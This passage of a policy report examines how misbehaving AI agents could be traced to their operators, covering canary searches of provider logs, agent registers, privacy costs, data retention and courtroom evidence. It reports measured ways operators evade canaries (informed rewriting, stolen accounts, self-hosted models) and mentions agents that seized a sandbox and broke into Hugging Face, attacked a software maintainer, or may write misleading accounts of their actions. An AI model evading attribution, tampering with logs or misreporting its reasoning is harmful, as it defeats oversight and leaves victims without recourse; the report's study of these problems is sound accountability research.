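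These incentives are a particular problem for registers because they affect lawful operators, whose accidents a register should be best at tracing. If a shopping agent disguises itself to avoid Amazon's block and then malfunctions on a small retailer's website, the retailer will not see an ID either.

### What it costs to evade a canary search

Operators can evade a log search by using someone else's account, without disguising anything in the conversation. The provider may find the right session, but the account will belong to a bystander. Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI services and resell access. In February 2025 it named four of the alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Investigators can evidently identify suspects behind stolen accounts, but doing so took a separate inquiry.

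An operator who uses their own account can try to alter what the agent reads before the provider receives it. This easily defeats exact-text canaries, because any rewording can break the match. Meaning-based canaries are harder to remove. Chocron and colleagues tested them against an operator who rewords everything, and against a better-informed one who knows every property the police might plant but not which ones they chose. The table shows how often the search still found the marked examples when they contained five planted properties.

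| Setting | No evasion | General rewording | Informed rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Hacking sessions | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% |

Web pages held up well because they repeat information in headings, menus and body text, so some of it usually survives. But a conversation may show a property in only one message. This is a problem for police investigating scams, who can plant signals most easily in conversations. The provider could recover 97.6% of reworded conversations by requiring only two of the five properties to match, but this would raise the false positive rate from 1.5% to 14.2%.

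Planting more properties makes recovery after rewriting more likely. In a separate test with nine properties in each conversation, informed rewriting reduced recovery from 100% to 84.7%. It also made messages about twice as long and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. A scam agent that loses a victim's name or the amount of a payment will make mistakes.

The hacking agent's performance fell more. It solved 46% of its challenges when the pages contained no canaries. With six planted properties, it solved 39% before informed rewriting and 17% after. With seven, it solved 31% before and 9% after. The canaries alone therefore seem to have made the task somewhat harder, but rewriting reduced the agent's success rate more.

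These losses come from tests with six, seven or nine properties, while the recovery rates in the table come from tests with five, and Chocron and colleagues caution against matching the two. Nobody has measured how much usefulness an operator would lose by reducing recovery to 19.2% for conversations. The loss could be smaller than the nine-property test suggests.

The best-informed operator in the experiments also knew how many properties the provider would look for and had the same detection software. This operator avoided detection by discarding any input that contained enough properties from the full list. But ordinary inputs contain those properties too, so the operator discarded many harmless ones.

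| Setting | Properties planted, and required for a match | Recovery without evasion | Provider's false positive rate | Ordinary inputs the operator lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 9 planted, 6 required | 79.0% | 0.20% | 84.0% |
| Web pages | 7 planted, 6 required | 76.7% | 0.23% | 45.9% |
| Hacking sessions | 7 planted, 7 required | 96.9% | 1.80% | 42.7% |

These stricter settings also have a drawback for the provider, which would miss about a fifth of marked conversations and nearly a quarter of marked web pages even if nobody tried to evade the search. The hacking figures are again rough because the sample was small.

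A fraudster who can contact more people might be able to tolerate losing 84% of conversations. To keep the same number of conversations, the agent would have to start about six times as many, and automated messages are cheap. Even without the extra contacts, the fraud in the earlier example would still bring in $1,600 if income fell in proportion. With no chance of punishment, it would be worth running as long as it cost less than that. Evasion would reduce the harm per contact but wouldn't deter the fraudster.

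An agent pursuing a particular company is less able to discard inputs, because it can't switch to another target. The method may therefore work better against targeted intrusions than against mass fraud, if investigators can place a canary where the agent will read it.

Rewriting also requires a separate model. If the operator rents it from another provider, that provider receives the original text, including the canaries, and a search of its logs could find them. To avoid this, the operator would have to run at least one model privately, and an operator who can do that may not need a hosted model.

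### Whether offenders would run their own models

Offenders could escape log searches by running their own models. The criminals described earlier, including the espionage group that used Claude Code, chose hosted models, but they had little reason to expect a canary search. Their choices therefore don't show what they would do if searches became routine.

Whether a fraudster would switch to a weaker, self-hosted model depends partly on how much they could still earn with it. In the earlier example, suppose self-hosting costs $1,500 and leaves a 10% chance of punishment through other evidence, such as payments. The expected penalty is $4,000, so the fraud is worthwhile only if it earns more than $5,500. The fraudster would switch if the weaker model could earn $8,000, but would give up if it could earn only $5,000.

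Open models are now close enough to closed ones in capability that switching is plausible for many purposes. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In late 2026, they were still only some months behind. The very largest open models need expensive servers, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single high-end gaming graphics card could run models as capable as the best available six to twelve months earlier.

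Even if the gap between open and closed models stays the same, it protects less over time. Once open models are capable enough to run scam calls, scammers no longer need closed ones, however far ahead those are. A persuasive text conversation probably takes less ability than a long intrusion into a well-defended network, so fraudsters are likely to switch to open models before sophisticated hackers do. The hacking agent in the canary experiments solved nearly half its challenges with a small open-weight model, but the researchers had set the difficulty to suit the experiment, so this is weak evidence of how it would perform against real companies.

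Many offenders would probably not run a model at home. They could get a capable model without any technical work from a hosting company that keeps no logs or ignores foreign police. They could also rent a machine and install an open-weight model on it. The machine's owner may have no record of what the agent read, but should have billing details and network addresses that investigators could request.

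Pushing offenders away from mainstream providers would make their attacks harder for those providers to detect. If the espionage group had used a private model, Anthropic could not have noticed the campaign or warned the victims. A provider that makes tracing too conspicuous might identify a few more offenders but miss many attacks it would otherwise have seen.

Careless operators have much less reason to switch to their own hardware. A company that doesn't expect its price-monitoring agent to misbehave will not buy hardware to hide it. Log searches could therefore remain useful for tracing accidents long after experienced criminals have switched.

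### If services refused unregistered agents

Most websites currently accept agents without an ID, so an agent loses little by not having one. A law could try to make registration worthwhile by requiring services to refuse unregistered agents.

If refusal cut an unregistered agent's earnings from $10,000 to $2,000, the fraudster in the earlier example could restore the full amount by paying a straw principal $500. If investigators traced 40% of frauds to a straw and identified the fraudster in a quarter of those cases, the chance of punishment would be 10%, and the fraudster would still expect to make $5,500. To deter the fraud, investigators would have to identify the fraudster in about 60% of the cases they traced to a straw, or straws would have to charge at least $6,000.

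The prices of fake accounts suggest that straw registrants would cost far less than that, although registering an agent with a face scan should cost more than buying a text message code. A refusal rule would therefore be much stronger if registrars limited the number of agents per person and investigated people whose agents repeatedly caused trouble. Both measures would inconvenience honest people who run many agents.

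Some agents would not need a straw registrant, because a service that mistook them for human users would not refuse them. An agent that hacked into a server would also bypass the registration check. The rule would have the most effect at services that already check their customers closely, such as banks opening accounts or telephone companies connecting thousands of automated calls.

Whether lawful operators evade registration would depend largely on what a service may do with the ID. If Amazon could demand registration and then refuse every registered shopping agent, Perplexity would have more reason to disguise its agent. A legislature could instead require services to accept registered agents on reasonable terms, with exceptions for security and abuse. Stores would object to losing control over who shops on their sites, but without such a requirement, a refusal rule could deter the operators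 most likely to register honestly.

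## What each method reveals about people who did nothing wrong

A law that made services accept registered agents might persuade more lawful operators to enrol, but it would also put more harmless people on file. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, operators registered 900, and only 12 of those caused incidents. An open register would let anyone look up the people behind the other 888. A sealed register would collect the same names but might disclose only 12. Provider logs don't require a list of operators, but they contain far more about each person, because the provider has to store ordinary conversations before anyone knows which ones will be relevant to an incident.

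| Method | What others learn, and when | What the record-keeper holds | Harmless people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open register | Anyone can look up the operator from the day of enrolment | Names, contacts and agents | Everyone enrolled |
| Sealed register | Services see an identifier at each use; an authority gets the name after a legal order | Names and agents, perhaps split between two bodies | Everyone enrolled, though authorities should learn few names |
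| Provider log search | Police get the matching account after an incident | Conversations linked to accounts | Everyone whose conversations the provider stores, and especially those it wrongly matches |
| Output mark naming only the provider | Anyone with a detector can learn at any time that AI was involved | The detection key | Everyone who publishes marked content, though the mark names none of them |
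| Output mark for each account | Anyone with the keys can link one customer's texts | A table of keys and accounts | Everyone who publishes marked content |

A mark that names only the provider reveals the least. It can still embarrass someone who asked Claude to translate their own essay if a reader takes the mark as proof that a machine wrote it.

### The case against agent IDs

An agent's requests can reveal more about a person than their browsing does. Visits to several airline websites suggest that someone is planning a trip. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, compares this with telling an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out, which is more than any airline needs to know.

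Flanagan, a digital identity consultant, wrote about the Internet Engineering Task Force's November meeting in San Francisco, where engineers discussed how agents could pass on their users' intentions and authority in a form that others can trace. She worries that different services could use the same information to link a person's activities. The identifier might show only that the visitor is an agent, while the accompanying details identify the user.

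One proposal from that debate shows why traceability and privacy conflict. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user's agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's, and any of the three could be at fault. If all three record the same chain identifier, an auditor can combine their records and find the mistake.

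But anyone else who collects that identifier can do the same with the records of a trip that went well, as Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge. Information that travels with a request can also show which agents took part earlier and roughly how large the task was, and they point out that companies already use similar technical traces to profile accounts.

Even a random ID can be used to track people if it stays the same. Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs to the cookies websites use for tracking, and warn that the times and details in incident reports could identify a user. They also expect pressure to attach more information to IDs. If a service found that some trait was more common among fraudsters, it might rank users by that trait and refuse honest people who share it.

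A central database of verified names also attracts thieves. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two popular services. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012. It found that the law restricted anonymous speech without clearly reducing illegal posts, and that users had moved to foreign sites.

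Officials may also find new uses for the data. Singapore's government promised to use its TraceTogether app only to trace Covid-19 contacts. In January 2021, it disclosed that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already used it in a murder case. Parliament then limited police access to investigations of serious crimes. He et al. expect the same pressure on their sealed register, where tracing could spread from serious crimes to civil disputes and minor infractions. They recommend that tracing powers expire unless legislators renew them.

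A register could discourage anonymous speech even if it never leaked. Flanagan mentions people who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. If a forum accepted anonymous comments from people but required a traceable ID from agents, those users would lose the anonymity that everyone else kept. Someone who wanted to criticise an employer might decide not to post, even if the forum could see only an ID number.

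The most intrusive version of registration would issue an ID only after someone had certified the agent as safe. An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and on what it knows, so a thorough certifier might want to read everything its user had told it, including details of illnesses, travel and relationships. Chan and colleagues concede that a certifier checking for hijacked agents would see the whole interaction history, and suggest testing the agent's behaviour instead. Attribution doesn't require certification, so a legislature could create a register without it.

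### How to make an ID less revealing

Services often need to know what an agent is allowed to do rather than who sent it. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning who gave it. For example, a car park could accept proof of payment from an agent without asking for its owner's name.

If a service does need an identifier, it can receive one that works nowhere else. A pharmacy might know an agent as 481 and a recruitment site might know it as 902, while only the registrar or the agent's provider could link the two numbers. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest this for services that don't need to compare records. They would also let an agent encrypt the chain identifier so that only a chosen auditor could read it.

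This makes attribution harder. If the runaway recommendation agent described earlier gave each forum a different number, the forums could not warn each other about it. Their complaints would still reach the same provider, which could match the numbers and shut the agent down. So the arrangement keeps much of the benefit of attribution for accidents, as long as the provider responds.

China's sealed register hides a person's name but gives each agent a single public address that it uses everywhere. Services could therefore pool their records and build a profile of one agent, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The register would not give them a name, but they might not need one, because the appointments an agent books for a household reveal whose agent it is. Using a different identifier for each service would make pooling harder but would not hide a name or home address in a booking.

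Chan and colleagues suggest requiring IDs only for large financial transactions and for contacting people, which would also protect privacy. The requirement for transactions is fairly easy to defend, since banks already identify their customers. Contacting people is a much broader category that includes both a scam call and a campaigner's email to a journalist. A rule for telephone companies that connect thousands of automated calls would therefore be easier to justify than one covering every message an agent sends.

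Another option is to require IDs only from businesses and governments, whose identities are mostly public already, and let courts order platforms to disclose what they know about individuals. This would protect ordinary users best, but the ID requirement would not cover lone fraudsters, and probably not the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, whose operator appears to have been a private individual.

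### Drones that broadcast an identifier

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires most drones to broadcast an identifier, their position and the position of the person flying them. Anyone nearby can pick up the signal with a phone. The owner's name stays in the FAA's registration records, which police can ask to see, so the rule resembles a sealed register in some ways.

Tyler Brennan, who owns the drone retailer RaceDayQuads, argued that the rule amounted to tracking people without a warrant. In *RaceDayQuads v. FAA* (2022), a federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. The court reasoned that pilots generally fly in the open and have no reasonable expectation of keeping their location private while flying. It also noted that the rule doesn't give the public access to owners' names or provide for storing the broadcasts for later searches. The FAA's original proposal would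 have sent the data over the internet to private companies, which would have kept it for six months, but the agency dropped that requirement. The court left room for a future challenge if the authorities used the signals to watch someone continuously.

The ruling only partly supports agent IDs. Passers-by can see a drone pilot standing in a field, but an agent may be ordering medicine for someone at home. Websites also routinely store the requests they receive, so an agent's ID would leave a searchable history, which the drone rule did not provide for.

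The broadcasts also did little to help investigators at first. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office found that police forces, which the rule was supposed to help, knew little about the drone signals or how to use them, and that the FAA had no timeline for giving police direct access to registration records. Pilots were by then already disclosing their location to anyone nearby.

### When domain owners' names disappeared

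Until May 2018, anyone could look up the name, postal address, email address and telephone number of most internet domain owners in a public register called WHOIS. Someone who ran a personal blog had to publish their home address, give false details, or use a service that listed its own details instead. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, allowed registrars to hide most of this information.

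Registrars hid more than the law required. In a 2021 paper, Lu and colleagues analysed 1.2 billion WHOIS records and found that over 85% of the large companies supplying the data had hidden European domain owners' details on a large scale. More than 60% had done the same for owners outside Europe, whom the GDPR often doesn't protect. Hiding everyone's details was presumably cheaper than working out who was entitled to privacy.

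In a 2021 survey by two anti-abuse groups, M3AAWG and the Anti-Phishing Working Group, 94% of 277 respondents said the missing data made it harder to link malicious domains to particular actors, and 70% said they could no longer deal with threats in time. The respondents relied on the data and chose to answer, so the survey probably overstates the effect on security work as a whole. The security company Recorded Future had found no increase in spam in the first 90 days after the change, although that is a short time and spam is only one kind of abuse.

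Criminals often gave false names in WHOIS, but investigators could still search for other domains registered with the same email address or telephone number. A fake address on one fraudulent shop might lead to fifty more. When investigators lost access to these records, they lost a way to link activities. Flanagan and others fear that agent IDs would allow the same kind of linking. A register that gives each service a different identifier would protect honest users from profiling but also make it harder for outsiders to find a fraudster's other agents.

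ICANN opened a pilot service in November 2023 through which investigators can request the hidden details, but each registrar decides whether to disclose them. Making a request is slower than searching a public directory, and investigators can't use the service to search for every domain registered with the same email address.

### How long providers keep conversations

Tracing incidents through provider logs requires no public list of names, but it works only because companies store what people say to their models. An operator's log may also include messages from people who never opened an account. For example, a patient who writes to a clinic's booking agent about a rash may not know which company's model will process the message or how long that company will keep it.

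The table summarises the main retention periods in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The figures for OpenAI's API come from a 2025 company statement.

| Service | Normal retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes a saved chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons |
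| OpenAI API | 30 days | Nothing for customers with zero-retention agreements |
| Claude, personal accounts | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days | Two years if flagged for misuse; up to five years, without identifying details, if the user allows training |
| Claude API | 30 days | Two years if flagged; different terms for zero-retention customers |
| Gemini apps | 18 months by default | 72 hours for temporary chats or if the user turns off activity saving; three years if a person has reviewed the chat |

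Keeping chats for a long time doesn't always help investigators. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so investigators may be unable to trace a chat in the three-year store to an account. The user still loses some privacy, because the text itself may contain a name or describe a recognisable situation.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, even for organisations whose zero-retention agreements had previously let them avoid storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests. Staff cannot read the conversations by default, and a tamper-proof log records each time an approved reviewer opens one.

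Many companies in regulated industries found the policy hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative, announced three months later, that lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before, according to the technology news site The Stack.

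This helps keep a bank's or hospital's records confidential, but it could make attribution harder. If a victim's complaint leads to one of these customers, the customer may control the evidence against itself. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain whether the company could still search the records on behalf of a victim or the police.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

A court can also override a retention policy. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to erase (Gross, 2026, *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*). The publishers wanted evidence of whether ChatGPT reproduced their journalism, but most of the people affected had nothing to do with the dispute.

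The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not the Enterprise or Edu plans, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025. In an October update, OpenAI wrote that it was still storing some data from April to September, though not conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Only a small legal and security team could access the stored data.

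The publishers separately asked for a sample of 120 million chats, which OpenAI negotiated down to 20 million, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to hand over the sample. OpenAI had removed identifying details, and the chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so they came from its ordinary records, not from those it kept because of the May 2025 order.

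Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them. They also alleged that OpenAI had assembled about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own searches before the lawsuit began. The case was awaiting a summary judgment ruling on November 2, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

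A court could make a similar order in a case about an AI agent. Preserving the suspected account's records would affect few people. But if the victim didn't know which account was responsible, a lawyer might ask the provider to stop deleting everyone's records.

### What police have asked for

Police already request chatbot records. OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information about 132 accounts. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but both AI use and police interest in it have grown since.

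Most such requests start with a known suspect, but investigators can also start with the text of a conversation and look for the person who wrote it. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it believed was the first known federal warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. Homeland Security agents were investigating a child abuse website, and a suspect had told an undercover agent about two exchanges with ChatGPT. The agents sought the account holder's details and other conversations. OpenAI provided data, but the investigators had identified their suspect from other information.

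Searching by text affects people whom police have no reason to suspect. After a fatal house fire in Denver in 2020, police obtained a warrant for the accounts of anyone who had searched Google for the address in the previous 15 days. Google found eight accounts, but had to search the records of a vast number of people to find them. Police eventually charged three teenagers. The Colorado Supreme Court allowed the evidence in 2023 because the police had acted in good faith, but declined to approve such warrants in general.

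A canary search works in a similar way. If five providers each searched 10,000 conversations with the same false positive rate as in the conversation experiment, their staff might have to review about 750 unrelated matches, even if police eventually learned the name behind only one account.

Some of those reviewers may work for other companies. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside firms review millions of conversations without users' consent. The court has not established whether that is true. A provider that searches logs for police should at least limit who can read the matches, since most will belong to innocent customers.

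### Retention, access and notice

A register creates a new database, while an investigation can search the many conversations that providers already keep for their own purposes. An occasional search therefore adds less intrusion than the size of the logs suggests. But if police came to rely on log searches, they would have a reason to ask providers to keep logs for longer. Safety concerns have already persuaded Anthropic, in its policy for its most capable models, to store conversations it used to discard.

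Keeping logs for 90 days instead of 30 would triple the number of conversations in storage at any time, assuming steady use, but would help only with incidents noticed in the second or third month. A provider could limit the intrusion by deleting conversations after 30 days and keeping only hashes of distinctive passages, linked to accounts. A victim who still had the exact wording could then get a match. Rewording the passage would prevent a match, and anyone with access to the hashes could use them to test guesses at short, predictable messages. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a similar use of hashes in audit records, and warn that even hashes reveal that an interaction took place at a certain time.

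A register entry may have to last for years to be useful, so who can query the register matters more than how long it keeps entries. A sealed register that held only names and keys, gave each service a different identifier and required a judge's approval to disclose a name would probably expose ordinary people less than months of stored conversations. That advantage largely disappears without effective courts. A government unchecked by courts could also demand a provider's logs, but the provider cannot hand over conversations it has already deleted.

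Logging queries makes misuse easier to detect, provided that the log covers the search itself. A log of only the conversations an employee opens would omit an automated scan of 10,000 others. Published totals can have the same gap. OpenAI's figure of 132 accounts is a count of disclosures and doesn't show how many people's records the company had to search.

People rarely learn that a search has included them. Neither China's sealed register nor the canary protocol provides for telling them, and an immediate warning could help a criminal destroy evidence. US wiretap law offers a compromise. It generally requires authorities to notify people named in an order within 90 days after surveillance ends, unless a judge postpones the notice. A similar rule would let the owner of a hijacked agent challenge a mistaken trace. For people whose conversations only appeared on a list of false matches, the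 provider could instead publish how many conversations it scanned and how many its staff read.

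## What courts and regulators can do with a register entry or a forensic match

A successful trace ends with a name or an account. Register entries and forensic matches are most useful to police deciding whom to question. They are less useful to a prosecutor or victim trying to prove that the account holder's agent did the damage, and they give a court very little basis for deciding who is liable unless a law gives them that effect.

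### Questioning, proof and liability

| Legal use | What someone must show | Register entry | Forensic match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding whom to question | A reason to think that a person or company has relevant information | Usually enough | Usually enough if the list of matches is short |
| Proving who acted | More likely than not in most civil cases; beyond reasonable doubt in criminal ones | Shows who enrolled the agent, not who directed it | Depends on how often the test errs and how many sessions the provider searched |
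| Assigning liability | A legal ground, such as carelessness or ownership | Little, unless a law presumes the registrant responsible | Little, since it leads to an account |

A US prosecutor can generally get a customer's name and payment details with a subpoena, which requires little evidence, but needs a warrant to read the customer's messages. A victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena whichever company has the name. English courts have had a similar power since the Norwich Pharmacal case of 1973, when the House of Lords ruled that an innocent party mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing may have to name the wrongdoer.

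Courts are more cautious when the alleged wrong is something an anonymous person wrote. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required plaintiffs to try to notify the writer and to produce evidence for each part of their claim. Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, could have tried a John Doe suit over the agent's blog post under existing law, but GitHub's records might have led only to a disposable email address.

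He and colleagues expect a legal proceeding to combine evidence tying an act to an agent with evidence tying the agent to a person. Strong evidence for one link can't make up for missing evidence for the other.

### When the law presumes that the owner is responsible

Number plates raise the same problem. A speed camera records the plate, and the plate leads to the registered keeper or owner, but someone else may have been driving. Legislatures have dealt with this in several ways:

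- In Britain, the keeper must tell the police who was driving. Refusing is an offence, with a fine of up to £1,000 and six penalty points, unless the keeper could not have found out with reasonable diligence.
- For red-light cameras, New York makes the owner pay up to $50 whoever was driving. The penalty does not count as a conviction, and an owner can escape it by showing that someone had stolen the car.
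- After an accident in New York, the owner is liable for the negligence of anyone who drove with permission. Courts presume permission until the owner produces substantial evidence against it.
- In Germany, the keeper generally has to pay for damage regardless of fault, but not if someone took the vehicle without consent and the keeper did nothing careless to make that possible.

These laws impose a duty or a presumption on a car's keeper because the keeper is easy to find and usually knows who had the car, but none treats the plate as proof of who drove. A legislature could take the same approach to AI agents, for example by presuming that the registrant authorised whatever the agent signed until the registrant shows otherwise.

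Such a presumption would make it riskier to act as a straw principal. Someone who lent their name for $200 could face a claim for $100,000, although the victim would collect little if the straw had no money. The presumption would be harder on honest registrants whose agents are hijacked. People notice when their car is gone, but a registrant's key still works after it is stolen, so the registrant may not learn of the theft until they are sued. The British approach is easier on them because it only requires them to pass on what they know.

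Companies that rent out models would probably want an exemption like the one car rental companies have. Since 2005, US federal law has barred states from holding a car rental company liable merely because it owns the car, if the company itself was not negligent.

### What a forensic match proves

In the earlier example of a canary search, a false positive rate of 1.5% put about 150 unrelated conversations out of 10,000 on the provider's list. Suppose exactly one of the 10,000 belonged to the agent the police were looking for. Chocron and colleagues found 96.4% of marked conversations at that setting, so the list would usually include the right conversation, but it would make up less than 1% of the list.

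In general, if a search covers *N* sessions with one true source, finds the source with probability *r* and has a false positive rate of *f*, the share of matches that are true is about:

*r* / (*r* + (*N* − 1)*f*)

If investigators repeat the search with new canaries and count only accounts that match every time, two searches square both *r* and *f*, and three searches cube them. The table compares the 96.4% setting with a stricter one that found 79.0% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.20%.

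| Search | Chance of finding the true source | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient setting, once | 96.4% | 150 | 0.6% |
| Strict setting, once | 79.0% | 20 | 3.8% |
| Lenient setting, twice | 92.9% | 2.2 | 29% |
| Strict setting, twice | 62.4% | 0.04 | 94% |
| Lenient setting, three times | 89.6% | 0.03 | 96% |

Two strict searches make a match fairly convincing, but they miss the source 38% of the time. Three lenient searches make a match more convincing and miss the source less often, if the police can reach the agent three times.

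All the figures for repeated searches assume errors are independent, but an innocent customer who matches once may well match again. If one in ten of the false matches from the first strict search recurred in the second, two innocent accounts would remain, and the share of true matches would fall from 94% to 24%.

The calculation also assumes that the true source is in the logs. If there were an even chance that the agent ran on a self-hosted model, the 94% would fall to 89%. If instead the police had to search 50,000 sessions at five providers, it would fall to 76%.

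A prosecutor with one strict match could mislead a jury by saying only that the test wrongly matches an innocent customer 0.2% of the time. Without other evidence, the chance that this customer was innocent would still be about 96%. The California Supreme Court overturned a robbery conviction over similar reasoning in *People v. Collins* (1968). Witnesses had described a blonde woman with a ponytail who left with a bearded Black man in a yellow car. The prosecutor assigned a probability to each feature, multiplied them and got a one in 12 million chance that a random couple would fit. The court objected that he had no evidence for the individual probabilities or for their independence. Even if his figure was right, it did not show how likely this couple was to have committed the robbery.

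Other evidence can make a weak match useful. If the scammer's payments went to a region where the true source and one in 20 innocent customers live, limiting the strict search to that region would leave about one false match instead of 20. The share of true matches would rise from 4% to 44%.

The police also have their own copy of the conversation. Provider staff could check the matching sessions against it for the same names, amounts and sequence of events, which is a more independent check than running the classifier again. The police would have to hand over the transcript as well as the list of properties.

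When a long random code matches exactly, the remaining doubt is about how the code got there and who was using the account.

Chocron and colleagues want providers and police to choose thresholds that suit the consequences of a false match. A list of 21 accounts, 20 of them innocent, might justify asking a provider to preserve its records, but it would not justify arresting all 21 account holders.

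### Whether a US court would admit the match

Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that were reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, judges have often asked about a method's error rate. A defence lawyer could point out that nobody has measured the rates above on a provider's real customers.

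Rule 702 applies if an expert relies on an AI system's output. In a May report, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explained that the rule does not clearly apply if no expert testifies. For example, a party might introduce the output through a technician who merely "pressed the button", or under Rule 902(13), which lets a certificate replace a witness in showing that a computer record is authentic.

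A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to such output. The version released for public comment in August 2025 covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple scientific instruments. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Some people thought the rule was premature. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

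On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to move the proposal forward. It redrafted the text to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence. Under the redraft, a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, and would have to give the other side reasonable notice. Judges could accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances.

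Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 was more than three years from taking effect in any form, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). LexVisio (2026) reported that the committee considering the rule had scheduled a small conference with technical experts for October 15. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's wider project on AI rules.

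Prosecutors could avoid much of the difficulty by using a classifier only to find the session, then showing the jury the conversation beside the messages that the police sent. This would not work for a watermark, because the detection score is the evidence. An expert would have to explain the statistics and the possibility that someone else altered the text, since attackers can forge watermarks.

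### Records kept by the party under suspicion

Courts expect digital evidence to come with a chain of custody, a record of who collected it and who has handled it since. Investigators usually calculate a hash of each file when they collect it, so anyone can later check that a copy is identical. Rule 902(14) allows a qualified person to certify such a copy in writing.

A hash cannot show that a log was complete or accurate when it was hashed. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from a sandbox that the agents had taken over, so a defence lawyer could ask whether the agents had altered those logs. Hugging Face's own records make tampering less plausible, because they come from a system under separate control.

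Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, start from the problem that in cases involving AI agents "the record is produced by the suspects". The company under investigation may control the logs, and agents that expect an inquiry may write misleading explanations of what they did. The paper therefore excludes an agent's own account of its reasoning as evidence of what caused the harm. It proposes separate recording software that the agents cannot influence, at five points:

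1. when an agent calls a model;
2. when it uses a tool;
3. when it sends a message to another agent;
4. when it writes to memory;
5. when it delegates a task.

The software numbers the entries at each point, so a log that jumps from 41 to 43 is missing an entry. Each entry also contains a hash of the one before, and the software continually publishes a short code that depends on the whole log. If a company later altered an old entry, the log would no longer match the published code. The company could keep these codes for years after deleting the conversations. However, an action that bypassed all five points would leave no gap in the numbering. Sardianos and colleagues also describe a design rather than a working system, and they have not established whether a company could afford to run it at full scale.

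They also propose limits on what investigators may claim from each kind of evidence.

| Tier | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story drawn from the logs | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed log with proof that nobody has altered it or removed entries | A description of what the system recorded |
| E2 | E1, plus replays that show what would have happened without a particular agent or action | A claim about what caused the harm |
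| E3 | E2, confirmed by independent records under separate control | Naming the person or organisation behind the agent |

These limits are stricter than the law. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had sealed its logs in this way before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the whole case would stay at E0. But a court would be unlikely to ignore that OpenAI admitted the agents were its own and that two companies' records agreed. The tiers are more useful as a warning about cases with a single set of logs and no admission.

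Judges can also penalise a party that destroys evidence. Under US federal civil procedure, parties must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once they should expect a lawsuit. If a company deletes records to keep the other side from using them, the judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company. A provider that routinely deletes logs after 30 days, before it has any reason to expect a claim, does not breach this duty. The victim therefore needs to warn the right provider quickly, even if it takes much longer to find out who held the account.

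### What the EU AI Act requires companies to log and report

The EU's AI Act will require some of the records a court would want. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26(6), the system's supplier and the organisation using it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Sardianos and colleagues consider six months short, because intruders can go unnoticed for a long time and lawsuits take even longer.

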